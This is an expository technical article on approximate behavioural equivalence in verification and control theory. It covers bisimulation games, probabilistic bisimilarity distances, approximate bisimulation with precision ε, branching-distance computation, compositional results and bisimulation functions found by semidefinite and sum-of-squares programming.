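# Approximate Behavioural Equivalence: Metrics, Epsilon-Bisimulation and the Robustness of Verified Properties

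## Exact equivalence of systems and why small numerical differences break it

Approximate behavioural equivalence is a set of methods from computer science and control theory for comparing two systems that behave nearly alike, such as a physical plant and a simplified model of it, or a random process and the same process with newly estimated probabilities. Usually an engineer has proved a property of the simpler system and wants to rely on it for the other. If the two systems are equivalent in the older, exact sense, the property holds for both. But changing the third decimal of a single number is often enough to break exact equivalence, and the numbers in models of the physical world come from measurement, which is never perfectly precise.

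### Transition systems and the matching game

The systems being compared are modelled as transition systems. A transition system has a set of states, one or more initial states, a rule that determines which states can follow which, and an observation for each state, which is all that an outsider sees. A transition may also carry a label, such as the control input that causes it. The set of states can be infinite, so *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) could treat finite programs and differential equations in one format. For a control system with n real-valued variables, *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (Pola, Girard and Tabuada, 2007) takes the points of n-dimensional space as the states and includes a transition from q to p when some input drives the system from q to p.

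A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states that starts from an initial state and in which the system can move from each state to the next. The reachable set contains every observation that occurs on some trajectory. Safety verification checks whether the reachable set contains any observation from a given unsafe set.

One printer has four states, which display idle, printing, done and jammed. It moves from idle to printing, then to either done or jammed, where it stays. A second printer has two separate states that both display printing. It can enter either from idle, but one leads only to done and the other only to jammed. Both printers have the same possible display sequences: idle, printing, then either done forever or jammed forever. They also have the same set of reachable displays.

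Yet the printers differ, and a game shows how. The game starts with a token on the initial state of each system. In every round, a challenger picks either token and moves it along a transition, and a responder must move the other token to a state with the same observation (by a transition with the same label, if there are labels). The responder loses if no such move exists and wins if play continues forever. The challenger can win on the printers by first moving the first printer's token to its printing state. The responder must then choose one of the second printer's two printing states, and the challenger moves the first printer's token to the outcome that the chosen state cannot reach.

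A bisimulation is a winning strategy for the responder, written down as a set R of pairs of states. For each pair (q₁, q₂) in R:

- the observations of q₁ and q₂ are equal;
- every transition from q₁ to some p₁ has an answer from q₂ to some p₂, with (p₁, p₂) again in R;
- every transition from q₂ to some p₂ has an answer from q₁ to some p₁, with (p₁, p₂) again in R.

Two systems are bisimilar if some such R relates every initial state of each system to an initial state of the other. If the challenger may move only the first system, R only has to ensure that the second can match those moves. R is then a simulation, and the second system simulates the first. The printer with one printing state simulates the printer with two, but not the other way round.

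Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation in the 1980s for concurrent programs. Girard and Pappas explain how it relates to weaker comparisons. Bisimilar systems simulate each other, systems that simulate each other produce the same sequences of observations, and systems with the same sequences have the same reachable set. In deterministic systems, where there is one initial state and each label allows at most one next state, having the same sequences implies bisimilarity. Safety depends only on the reachable set, but the stronger relations are used to reduce computation. Comparing all sequences takes a lot of computation for finite systems and is infeasible for most infinite ones, while checking a simulation between finite systems takes polynomial time.

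### What a verifier gains from bisimulation

A model checker is a program that decides whether a model of a system has a given property. It may have to explore so many states that it runs out of memory or time, a problem known as state-space explosion. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances* (Tang, 2018) describes one remedy, which is to merge bisimilar states before checking. If the printer with two printing states were changed so that each of them could lead to both outcomes, it would be bisimilar to the simpler printer, and merging those two states would produce exactly the simpler printer. The merged system is called the quotient of the original. A real model may shrink much more than this one, or hardly at all.

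Most of the properties are statements about trajectories, built from a few temporal operators. "Always p" holds on a trajectory if p is true at every position. "Eventually p" holds if p is true at some position. "p until q" holds if q is true at some position and p is true at every position before it. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, take "until" as basic and define "eventually p" as "true until p" and "always p" as "not eventually not p". Every trajectory of either printer satisfies "not done until printing", but some trajectories violate the safety property "always not jammed".

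If two systems are bisimilar, every trajectory of each matches a trajectory of the other, with the same observations at every position. A formula built from these operators therefore holds on all trajectories of the small system exactly when it holds on all trajectories of the large one. If one system only simulates the other, a formula that holds on every trajectory of the simulating system also holds on every trajectory of the simulated one. But a violation in the simulating system may have no counterpart in the simulated one, so it doesn't settle whether the formula holds there.

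### One probability changes by 0.001

Many systems change state at random, and these are usually modelled as labelled Markov chains. A labelled Markov chain has a finite set of states, each with a label and a probability distribution over the next state. The labels represent observations. For example, van Breugel (2017) suggests in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances* that a label in a model of a program could record whether a certain variable is zero.

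John Kemeny and Laurie Snell had already studied when one may lump states of a Markov chain together. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, brought the idea to labelled chains. A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation R on the states such that any two related states s and t have the same label and, for every equivalence class C of R, the same total probability of moving into C. In symbols, with τ(s)(C) for the probability that the next state after s lies in C,

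$$\ell(s)=\ell(t)\quad\text{and}\quad \tau(s)(C)=\tau(t)(C)\ \text{ for every class } C.$$

Bisimulation compares the total probability of moving into each class of equivalent states, so a state that moves to each of two equivalent states with probability 0.5 can be bisimilar to a state that moves to just one of them with probability 1.

Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL*, a logic that combines temporal operators with bounds on probabilities. Merging such states is a standard step in probabilistic model checkers such as Storm. Chen, van Breugel and Worrell (2012) call this a widely used compression technique and regard a system and its quotient, the system that results from merging, as indistinguishable.

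Let s and t be two states with the same label. Each moves with probability 0.5 to a state labelled heads and with probability 0.5 to a state labelled tails, and the chain stays where it lands. These states are bisimilar. If the probabilities at t change to 0.501 for heads and 0.499 for tails, s and t are no longer bisimilar. No bisimulation can put heads and tails in one class, because their labels differ, and the probability of entering the class of heads is now 0.5 from s but 0.501 from t. The logic also distinguishes s from t, because "the probability of eventually reaching heads exceeds 0.5" is true at t and false at s.

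If both successors had carried the same label and behaved alike, the change would not have broken equivalence, because the definition would have compared 0.501 + 0.499 with 0.5 + 0.5, and these sums are equal. But a verifier cannot count on changes being harmless, and Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that the probabilities usually come from experiments and are often approximations.

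Better data does not solve this problem, because refining an estimate breaks every equivalence that depended on the old value. Van Breugel imagines a million flips of a biased coin with 485,421 heads, and a model that uses 0.48 for the probability of heads. A hundred million flips then give 48,542,167 heads, and the modeller refines the figure to 0.485. If the two outcomes carry different labels, the state that represents the flip is now equivalent neither to its fair counterpart nor to the version that used 0.48.

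A numerical difference at one state can also break the equivalence of states that lead to it. Tang considers Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's scheme for simulating a die with repeated flips of a fair coin, in which each of the six faces comes up with probability 1/6. If the coin is biased, no intermediate state is equivalent to any intermediate state of the fair version.

### Two outputs that differ in the third decimal

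Real-valued systems have the same weakness even without randomness. *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation* (van der Schaft, 2004) defines bisimulation for linear differential equations with inputs, disturbances and outputs. If two states are related and both systems receive the same input, then for every disturbance on either system there must be a disturbance on the other that keeps the states related and the outputs exactly equal as real numbers at all later times.

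A stripped-down case is enough to see the consequence. Let each of two systems have a single real number as its state, with no inputs or disturbances, and let time advance in steps. One system multiplies its state by 0.5 at each step and the other by 0.501. Both output the state. From the starting value 1 the outputs run

1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …

1, 0.501, 0.251001, 0.125752, …

The gap peaks at 0.001001 after two steps, then shrinks towards zero. For most engineering purposes the two systems are the same. But a pair (x₁, x₂) in a bisimulation must satisfy x₁ = x₂ now and 0.5x₁ = 0.501x₂ one step later. Both equations hold only when x₁ = x₂ = 0, so the systems match exactly only when they are at rest.

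van der Schaft proved that for deterministic systems, bisimulation is equivalent to equality of external behaviour. Any comparison that requires identical outputs will separate these two systems, even if it does without the disturbances and counter-disturbances in the definition of bisimulation. Girard and Pappas add that exact relations leave no room for error, which limits how far a model can be compressed. An engineer who wants to replace a fifty-variable model with a five-variable one normally has to accept some error.

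### From a yes-or-no relation to a distance

Alessandro Giacalone, Chi-Chang Jou and Scott Smolka were the first to observe this lack of robustness, in 1990, and they proposed a remedy, which van Breugel recounts. An equivalence relation amounts to a function that assigns 0 to a pair of equivalent states and 1 to any other pair. The three suggested letting the function take any value between 0 and 1, where a small value should mean similar behaviour and 0 exact equivalence. Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, adds that, even apart from uncertain data, small differences should not count the same as large ones. Under a yes-or-no relation, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.501 and one that does so with probability 0.9 are both just classed as not equivalent to a fair coin.

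Each law of an equivalence relation has a counterpart for the new function d. Reflexivity becomes d(s, s) = 0, symmetry becomes d(s, t) = d(t, s), and transitivity becomes the triangle inequality, d(s, u) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, u). Adding a tolerance to the old relation instead would have lost transitivity. "Differs by at most 0.001" relates 0.500 to 0.501 and 0.501 to 0.502, but not 0.500 to 0.502, so it does not divide the states into classes that can be merged. With the triangle inequality, we can still conclude that 0.500 and 0.502 differ by at most the sum of the two errors, 0.002.

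A function with these three properties is a pseudometric. It is a metric if, in addition, only identical things are at distance zero. The ordinary distance between numbers is a metric, with |0.501 − 0.5| = 0.001. Comparing points of the plane by their first coordinate alone gives only a pseudometric, since the distance between the different points (3, 7) and (3, 9) is |3 − 3| = 0. Behavioural distances are pseudometrics by design, because two different states can be bisimilar.

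To get from distances between single points to distances between whole systems, one needs a way to compare sets. The Hausdorff distance between sets A and B is

$$h(A,B)=\max\Big\{\sup_{a\in A}\inf_{b\in B}|a-b|,\ \sup_{b\in B}\inf_{a\in A}|a-b|\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Between {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5} it is 4, because the nearest point to 5 in the smaller set is 1. Girard and Pappas use it to measure how far apart two reachable sets are. For the systems with factors 0.5 and 0.501, both started at 1, the distance between the reachable sets is 0.001001.

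The same formula applies to sets of trajectories, with the largest gap over time replacing |a − b|. Girard warns in *Symbolic Control of δ-GAS Systems* that this version is generally hard to compute, because the right partner for a trajectory may depend on its entire future. Approximate bisimulation avoids this difficulty by choosing the partner one transition at a time and requiring only that the outputs stay close.

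Comparing random moves requires a different tool, the coupling. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has them as its marginals; van Breugel describes it as a plan for transporting probability from one to the other. For the fair coin and the 0.501 coin, one coupling puts 0.5 on (heads, heads), 0.499 on (tails, tails) and 0.001 on (tails, heads). The fair coin still shows tails with probability 0.499 + 0.001 = 0.5, and the other coin still shows heads with probability 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.501. Flipping the coins independently is also a coupling, but the results then disagree half the time instead of with probability 0.001.

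*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) uses couplings to restate Larsen and Skou's definition. An equivalence relation R is a probabilistic bisimulation if related states have equal labels and some coupling of their next moves puts all its weight on pairs in R. For the two coins, every coupling puts a weight of at least 0.001 on mismatched pairs. The bisimilarity distance, the most widely studied behavioural distance for labelled Markov chains, is the least probability of meeting such a mismatch at any point in a run. For the simulated die, Tang gives a distance of about 0.036 between the initial states of the fair version and a biased version whose coin lands heads with probability 0.51.

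From here on, ε is a gap between outputs and δ is a gap between probabilities, although much of the literature uses ε for both. The outputs of the systems with factors 0.5 and 0.501 stay within ε = 0.001001 of each other, and the probabilities of the two coins differ by δ = 0.001.

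## Approximate bisimulation: matching every move with outputs that stay close

Girard and Pappas relax one condition of the matching game by allowing the observations of related states to differ by at most ε. This requires a way to measure distance between observations, so they work with metric transition systems, in which the set of states and the set of observations each have a metric. If the observation is a room temperature, the metric can be the difference in degrees.

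Take two such systems with the same labels and the same set of possible observations. Write g(q₁, q₂) for the distance between the observations of a state q₁ of the first and a state q₂ of the second. A set R of pairs of states is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if, for every pair (q₁, q₂) in R:

- g(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε;
- every transition from q₁ to some p₁ has an answer from q₂ to some p₂, with the same label and with (p₁, p₂) again in R;
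- every transition from q₂ to some p₂ has an answer from q₁ to some p₁, with the same label and with (p₁, p₂) again in R.

The two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if some such R relates every initial state of each system to an initial state of the other. Setting ε = 0 gives exact bisimulation. Without the last condition on R, R is an approximate simulation, in which only the second system has to match the first system's moves.

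The bound on g covers only the current outputs, but each matching move must lead to another pair in R, where the same bound applies. The outputs therefore stay within ε however many steps the systems take. R is usually smaller than the set of all pairs with outputs within ε, because some pairs have close outputs now but not later. The states themselves need not be close, and they may even have different numbers of variables.

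In the relaxed game, the challenger still moves first and the responder answers with the same label, but the responder now loses only if no such answer exists or the outputs are ever more than ε apart. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, contrast this order of play with robust control, where a single control action must work against every disturbance. The responder's task is easier because its answer may depend on the move just made, though not on future moves.

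### Two systems with a constant bias

Let each of two systems have one real number as its state and show that number as its output. At each step both receive an input u, which can be any real number. Writing x′ and y′ for the next states, let

$$x' = 0.5x + u, \qquad y' = 0.5y + u + 0.1,$$

and start both from the same value. The input is the label of the transition, so the responder has to use the same u as the challenger and has exactly one legal answer.

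Let R contain all pairs with |x − y| ≤ 0.2. The outputs of related states are then within 0.2 by definition. To check the moves, subtract one equation from the other. The input cancels, which leaves x′ − y′ = 0.5(x − y) − 0.1, and therefore

$$|x'-y'| \le 0.5\cdot 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.$$

The new pair is in R again, so the systems are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.2. Each step halves the old error and adds 0.1 of new error, and these two effects balance at 0.2. Starting from zero, the gap grows to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. No smaller precision works, because the gap after k steps is 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵏ), which eventually exceeds any value below 0.2.

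If 0.5 is replaced by 1.1 in both equations, the gap y − x at each step is 1.1 times its previous value plus 0.1, so it runs 0, 0.1, 0.21, 0.331 and so on. After k steps it is 1.1ᵏ − 1, which is more than 116 at step 50. The responder's moves are all forced, so the challenger can beat any finite precision ε by playing long enough, even though the two equations still differ by 0.1.

Unstable systems generally behave this way. For linear systems with unstable parts, Girard and Pappas therefore require those parts to match exactly and allow error only in the stable parts.

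The answer also depends on treating u as a label. In their treatment of linear systems, the label is the elapsed time, and the inputs are disturbances that each player chooses freely. The responder could then answer an input u to the first system with u − 0.1 to the second, and the gap would stay at zero even with the factor 1.1. A precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantities the two systems must share. For example, the label should include a command that an operator sends to both systems, but not a gust of wind that is represented differently in each model.

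### Why tolerances add

In *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, Girard (2013) gives three small systems whose outputs are numbers. Each starts in a state with output 0, and we can let it stay in whatever final state it reaches.

- System A moves to a state with output 1, and from there to either 2 or 4.
- System B moves to one of two states with output 1. One of these leads only to 2 and the other only to 4.
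- System C moves to 1 and then to 3.

A and B are the two printers from the previous section with numbers in place of displays. C is approximately bisimilar to both A and B with precision 1, because 3 is at distance 1 from both 2 and 4. But A and B are not approximately bisimilar to each other with precision 1, because the challenger can play as it did on the printers and leave the outputs at 2 and 4. These are at distance 2, which is the best precision for A and B.

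So approximate bisimilarity with a fixed precision is not transitive. Precisions do add along a chain, however, as Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2009) state in a more general form in *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems*. Suppose R₁₂ relates T₁ to T₂ with precision ε₁₂, and R₂₃ relates T₂ to T₃ with precision ε₂₃. The composed relation relates q₁ to q₃ whenever some state q₂ of T₂ is related to both. By the triangle inequality, the outputs of q₁ and q₃ are at most ε₁₂ + ε₂₃ apart. T₂ can match any move from q₁ with a move from q₂, and T₃ can match that with a move from q₃. The states reached in T₁ and T₃ are again both related to a state of T₂, so T₁ and T₃ are approximately bisimilar with precision ε₁₂ + ε₂₃.

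Girard and Pappas define the bisimulation distance between two systems as the infimum of all precisions with which they are approximately bisimilar. This distance is symmetric, is zero between a system and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality because tolerances add. It is therefore a pseudometric, provided it may take the value ∞ for pairs like the one with factor 1.1. For A, B and C the triangle inequality holds with equality, since 1 + 1 = 2.

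One could restore transitivity by requiring only that two systems be approximately bisimilar at some finite precision. Girard and Pappas note that this relation is an equivalence. It is very coarse, though, because it relates any two systems that accept every label in every state and whose outputs are bounded.

### Reachability, language and bisimulation distances

The language of a system is the set of its observed trajectories, including their labels. The language distance between two systems is the Hausdorff distance between their languages, where trajectories with different labels count as infinitely far apart. The reachability distance is the Hausdorff distance between their reachable sets. For all metric transition systems,

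$$\text{reachability distance} \le \text{language distance} \le \text{bisimulation distance}.$$

Girard, Julius and Pappas (2008), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, give a short proof by induction of the main step. Take any trajectory of the first system. Its initial state has a related initial state in the second. Each transition has an answer that leads to a related state, so the answers together form a trajectory of the second system with the same labels and with outputs within ε at every position. This bounds the language distance. The reachability distance follows because every reachable output lies on some trajectory, and the output at the same position of the partner trajectory is no further away than the language distance allows. (This is also why the bisimulation distance is useful for safety, the subject of a later section.)

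The language distance corresponds to an easier game, in which the responder sees the challenger's whole trajectory before answering. With A and B, a responder who knows that the trajectory ends in 4 will pick the middle state of B that leads to 4. The language distance between A and B is therefore 0, while their bisimulation distance is 2.

| Systems | Reachability | Language | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
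| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biased pair, factor 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Biased pair, factor 1.1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The reachability distance is 0 for both biased pairs because the input can be any real number, which lets each system reach every real number in a single step. This distance compares only which outputs can occur, so it doesn't measure whether the two systems produce similar outputs at the same time under the same commands.

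For deterministic systems, the language and bisimulation distances are equal, because the responder never has a choice to make and so gains nothing from knowing later moves in advance. One can also write down the relation directly by pairing the states that the two systems reach under the same sequence of labels, since the outputs of paired states are never further apart than the language distance. Both systems in each biased pair are deterministic, so it was enough to follow a single sequence of gaps.

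This equality depends on labels having to match exactly. *Linear and Branching System Metrics* (de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga, 2009) compares systems by the values their states display, and there the two kinds of distance can differ even for deterministic systems. For example, suppose B's middle states show 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 1, and all transitions carry the same label. B is then deterministic in the sense that its exact sequence of outputs determines its sequence of states. But when A moves to 1, B's two middle states match it equally well, so the responder still has to guess which to choose. The language distance is 0.1, while the bisimulation distance is still 2.

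### When distance zero means exact equivalence

Bisimilar systems are at distance zero. The converse can fail, because an infimum of zero only says that every positive tolerance works.

Suppose a system starts at a state with output 2 and can move to any of infinitely many states, with outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, where it then stays. A second system has all the same moves and can also move to a state with output 0. If the challenger makes this extra move, then for any positive ε fixed in advance, the responder can move to a state with output 1/n less than ε. The distance between the systems is therefore zero, but they are not bisimilar, because no state of the first has output 0.

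Girard and Pappas exclude such cases with regularity conditions. The set of initial states must be compact (in finite-dimensional space, closed and bounded), and the observation must depend continuously on the state. For each label, the set of possible next states must be compact and vary continuously with the current state. A label available at some state must also be available at all states close enough to it. In the example, the set of next states {1, 1/2, 1/3, …} is not compact because it lacks its limit 0.

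Under these conditions, distance zero implies exact bisimilarity. The proof takes a move and considers the responder's answers for smaller and smaller tolerances. Since the set of possible answers is compact, some sequence of these answers converges to a state in the set, and continuity ensures that this limit works for every tolerance.

All finite systems satisfy the conditions. So do differential equations with bounded disturbances, under standard continuity and convexity assumptions. Partial differential equations may fail a further condition, that the sets of next states have compact neighbourhoods, because their states lie in spaces of functions.

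### Computing the branching distance

To find the bisimulation distance, one can compute for each pair of states the largest gap that the challenger can force. This number is the branching distance of the pair, a notion that Girard and Pappas take from de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga. The computation starts with f₀ = g, the present gap, and repeats

$$f_{i+1}(q_1,q_2)=\max\Big\{g(q_1,q_2),\ \sup_{q_1\to p_1}\ \inf_{q_2\to p_2} f_i(p_1,p_2),\ \sup_{q_2\to p_2}\ \inf_{q_1\to p_1} f_i(p_1,p_2)\Big\},$$

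where the answer always carries the same label as the move. The supremum is the challenger's choice and the infimum is the responder's. So fᵢ(q₁, q₂) is the largest gap that the challenger can force within i rounds. It can only rise as i grows, and its limit is the branching distance.

For A and B, the values for the initial states and for each pair of middle states start at 0. After one round, the value for A's middle state and either middle state of B rises to 2, because the challenger can move A to the outcome that B cannot reach from that state. The value for the initial states stays at 0 until the second round, when it also rises to 2 because both of the responder's options now have the value 2. A third round changes nothing, so the computation stops.

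The iteration always stops on finite systems because the values never decrease and can take only finitely many levels. Each value is the distance between some output of one system and some output of the other. Girard and Pappas add that the number of rounds is polynomial in this case.

On infinite systems the computation may never finish. For the biased pair with factor 0.5, started together, it produces 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2 but never reaching it. After ten rounds it gives about 0.1998. Stopping early gives a number that is too small, which is unsafe for a verifier because the true outputs may differ by more than that number.

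The alternative is to solve for the limit directly. The branching distance f satisfies the equation above with f in place of both fᵢ and fᵢ₊₁, and it is the smallest function that does. For the biased pair, the solution is

$$f(x,y)=\max\{|x-y|,\ 0.2\}.$$

A gap of at most 0.2 can approach 0.2 later but not exceed it, and a larger gap only shrinks. The function max{|x − y|, 1} also solves the equation. It overstates the distance but is still a valid bound, as is any function that satisfies the equation with ≥ in place of =. Such functions are called bisimulation functions, and the next section uses them where the exact equation is too hard to solve.

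The pairs of states (q₁, q₂) with f(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε form the largest approximate bisimulation with precision ε. For regular systems, f also gives a distance between the systems. The challenger picks an initial state of either system, the responder picks an initial state of the other, and the bisimulation distance is the value of f at that pair under best play.

Taking the largest gap over time suits safety properties, which a single bad moment can violate. *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems* extends the framework to other measures, including discounted sums and long-run averages. Under the long-run average, the systems with factors 0.5 and 0.501 from the previous section are at distance zero because the gap between them tends to zero. *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems* (2011) starts from an arbitrary distance between trajectories and shows that, if this distance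 has a recursive form, the matching branching distance is again a least fixed point. Fahrenberg, Legay and Quaas, in *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games*, give a general method for computing all the common types of branching distance by translating them into games in which the players build a path.

### Replacing the parts of a larger system

Engineers usually build a large system from components and would like to simplify each one separately. The basic result concerns synchronous composition, in which two components take every transition together under a shared label. The composition's state is the pair of component states, and its output is the pair of component outputs. If T₁ is approximately bisimilar to S₁ with precision ε₁, and T₂ to S₂ with precision ε₂, then the composition of T₁ and T₂ is approximately bisimilar to the composition of S₁ and S₂ with precision ε₁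 + ε₂.

This assumes that the distance between pairs of outputs is the sum of the two gaps, as in Julius and colleagues. In the proof, two composite states are related when their corresponding components are related. A joint move consists of one move in each component, both with the same label. Each of these moves has a matching move with that label in the related component, and the two matching moves together form a joint move. If the distance is instead the larger of the two gaps, the same argument gives the larger of the two tolerances.

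An engineer can therefore simplify the components one at a time, then compose and analyse the small versions without building the full composite. If one component changes, the bounds for the others still hold. Julius and colleagues also allow components to synchronise on labels that are close rather than equal, for instance when signals arrive at slightly different times. The output tolerances still add, but the composition of the simplified components must allow a wider mismatch between labels.

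The language distance composes in the same way, but the reachability distance does not. For example, suppose two crossing traffic lights change at every tick, with output 0 for red and 1 for green. If the first starts red and the second starts green, they are never green together. If the second light is replaced by one that starts red, the two lights turn green together. The reachability distance between the old light and the new one is 0, because both have the reachable set {0, 1}. The language distance between them is 1, so an engineer who checked it would have seen the change.

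In synchronous composition, neither component reads the other's output. With feedback, an output error in one component becomes an input error in the other and may come back larger. Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, treats two differential equations in which each receives the other's state as an input. Suppose that the bound on the gap in component i decays at rate λᵢ, while an input gap pushes it up at a rate of at most γᵢ times the size of that input gap. A constant input gap of size e then leaves a lasting gap of at most (γᵢ/λᵢ)e. An error that travels once around the loop is multiplied by at most the product of the two factors, and the bounds combine into one for the whole system if

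$$\frac{\gamma_1\gamma_2}{\lambda_1\lambda_2}<1.$$

Control engineers call this a small-gain condition. If both decay rates are 1, one component may double an error when the other multiplies it by 0.4, since the product, 0.8, is below 1. If the other multiplies it by 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The whole system might still be well behaved, but no weighted sum of the two component bounds would pass the test used in Girard's proof.

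In large networks, a simplified component may output rounded values that do not exactly match its neighbour's inputs. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) allows a specified amount of mismatch at each connection and gives conditions under which approximate bisimulation of the parts carries over to the network. Larger mismatches make the network's behaviour less deterministic and its analysis more conservative.

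In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to components with random noise. They first bound the expected size of the gap (or of a power of it) between each noisy component and a noise-free copy, then relate the copies to finite models. Earlier work on stochastic networks had typically established only approximate simulation, which is one-sided, so failing to find a controller for the simplified model does not rule out one for the real system.

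They tested the method on temperature control in a circular chain of rooms, increasing the number of rooms from six to fourteen. Beyond a small number of rooms, building the model from its parts was much faster than building it in one piece, and the advantage grew with every added room. The one-piece method failed to converge beyond ten rooms.

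## Proving closeness with a bisimulation function

The equation for the branching distance can rarely be solved exactly for systems with real-valued variables, but verification usually requires only an upper bound. A bisimulation function provides this bound, and verifying that a function qualifies only requires checking inequalities.

### From a function to a relation

A bisimulation function V assigns a number V(q₁, q₂) ≥ 0 to each pair of states and meets two conditions:

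- V(q₁, q₂) is at least the output gap g(q₁, q₂);
- every transition of either system has an answer from the other, with the same label, after which V is no larger than before.

For any c ≥ 0, the pairs of states with V ≤ c form an approximate bisimulation with precision c. The first condition ensures that the outputs of such a pair are at most c apart. The second ensures that any move by one system can be matched by a move of the other that keeps V at most c, so the new pair is in the same set, as the definition requires. Girard and Pappas write the second condition with a supremum and an infimum, so they also assume closed level sets and compact sets of next states, which guarantee that a best matching move exists.

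A simulation function is the one-sided version, in which only the first system's moves need answers.

The previous section gave V(x, y) = max{|x − y|, 0.2} for the system x′ = 0.5x + u and its shifted copy y′ = 0.5y + u + 0.1. The first condition holds. The second holds if V does not increase after a step. The new gap is at most 0.5|x − y| + 0.1, so a gap of at most 0.2 stays within 0.2. If |x − y| is larger than 0.2, then 0.1 is less than half of it, so the new gap is smaller than the old one. V does not increase in either case. The plain gap |x − y| would fail the second condition, because equal states have gap 0 now and 0.1 after one step.

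The precision depends on where the two systems can start. Suppose x can start anywhere in [0, 1] but y only in [0, 0.5]. The challenger picks x = 1, the responder's best reply is y = 0.5, and the precision is V(1, 0.5) = 0.5.

### A Lyapunov function for two systems at once

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function of a system's state that does not increase along any trajectory. Engineers use it to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. A bisimulation function is used in the same way for two systems treated as one, whose output is the difference between their outputs. However, it need not be zero anywhere, and it only has to show that this difference stays within a bound.

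In continuous time, the second condition becomes a condition on a derivative. Girard and Pappas look for a differentiable function q that is at least the squared output gap and does not increase under matched moves. Then V = √q is a bisimulation function.

Take two systems without inputs, ẋ = −x and ẏ = −2y, which output their states. If both start at 1, their outputs are e⁻ᵗ and e⁻²ᵗ, and the gap rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.25 before it shrinks. The squared gap (x − y)² is therefore not a valid q, but a small extra term repairs it:

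$$q=(x-y)^2+\tfrac18 y^2,\qquad \dot q=-2\,(x-1.5y)^2\le 0.$$

The extra term allows for the gap that opens later because y decays faster. At the starting point, V = √(1/8) ≈ 0.354, which is a valid but loose bound on the true maximum gap of 0.25.

### Linear systems: solving a matrix inequality

For linear systems a computer can search for q. Let system i have the equations ẋᵢ = Aᵢxᵢ and yᵢ = Cᵢxᵢ. Stack the two states into one vector x, put A₁ and A₂ on the diagonal of a matrix A, and let C = [C₁ −C₂], so that Cx is the output gap. The candidate is V(x) = √(xᵀMx) for a symmetric matrix M with

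$$M\succeq C^{\mathsf T}C,\qquad A^{\mathsf T}M+MA\preceq 0.$$

Here P ⪰ Q means that xᵀPx ≥ xᵀQx for every x. The first inequality makes V at least as large as the output gap. The second stops V from increasing, because the derivative of xᵀMx is xᵀ(AᵀM + MA)x. Both inequalities are linear in the unknown entries of M, so semidefinite programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, can solve them. In the example above, M has diagonal entries 1 and 9/8 and off-diagonal entries −1. The best possible M for that starting point would lower the bound only from 0.354 to about 0.343, so most of the looseness comes from using a quadratic form.

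Girard and Pappas proved that a solution exists whenever both systems are asymptotically stable, meaning that all their trajectories tend to zero. Any two such systems with bounded sets of initial states are therefore approximately bisimilar, even if they are unrelated, though the precision may be too poor to be useful.

Disturbances require one more term. A quadratic V is zero when both states are zero, so it would force two systems that start there to produce identical outputs for ever. Girard and Pappas use V(x) = max{α, √(xᵀMx)} instead, where the constant α covers the gap that disturbances can sustain. They strengthen the second inequality to

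$$A^{\mathsf T}M+MA+2\lambda M\preceq 0,\qquad \lambda>0,$$

so that √(xᵀMx) decays at rate λ or faster when there are no disturbances. If disturbances Bᵢuᵢ enter the two systems, α must satisfy

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac1\lambda\ \max_{x^{\mathsf T}Mx=1}\ \max_{u_1}\ \min_{u_2}\ x^{\mathsf T}M(\bar B_1u_1+\bar B_2u_2)$$

and the same inequality with the roles of u₁ and u₂ exchanged. (The bars mean that each Bᵢ is padded with zeros to fit the stacked state.) This is the fastest push that one side can give the gap when the other side responds as well as it can, divided by the rate of decay.

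Their small example compares ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u, where u can take any value in [0, 1], with ẋ₂ = −x₂. Both systems decay at rate 1 and the input is at most 1, so the bisimulation function is V = max{|x₁ − x₂|, 1}. No smaller constant would work, because holding u at 1 drives the gap between x₁ and x₂ from 0 towards 1.

### Polynomial systems: searching for sums of squares

If the equations are polynomials, q can be a polynomial. Both q minus the squared output gap and −q̇ must then be nonnegative everywhere. Deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative becomes intractable quickly as the number of variables grows, but a sum of squares of polynomials is always nonnegative, and a computer can search for one efficiently. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = zᵀQz, where z is a vector of monomials such as 1, x, y, x² and xy, and Q ⪰ 0. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations for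 Q, so the search is again a semidefinite program. Girard and colleagues run it with SOSTOOLS, a Matlab toolbox, on systems without disturbances.

For example, an engineer may want to replace ẋ = −x − x³ by its linear approximation ẏ = −y. One solution is

$$q=(x-y)^2+\tfrac18x^4,\qquad -\dot q=2\left(x-y+\tfrac12x^3\right)^2+\tfrac12x^4.$$

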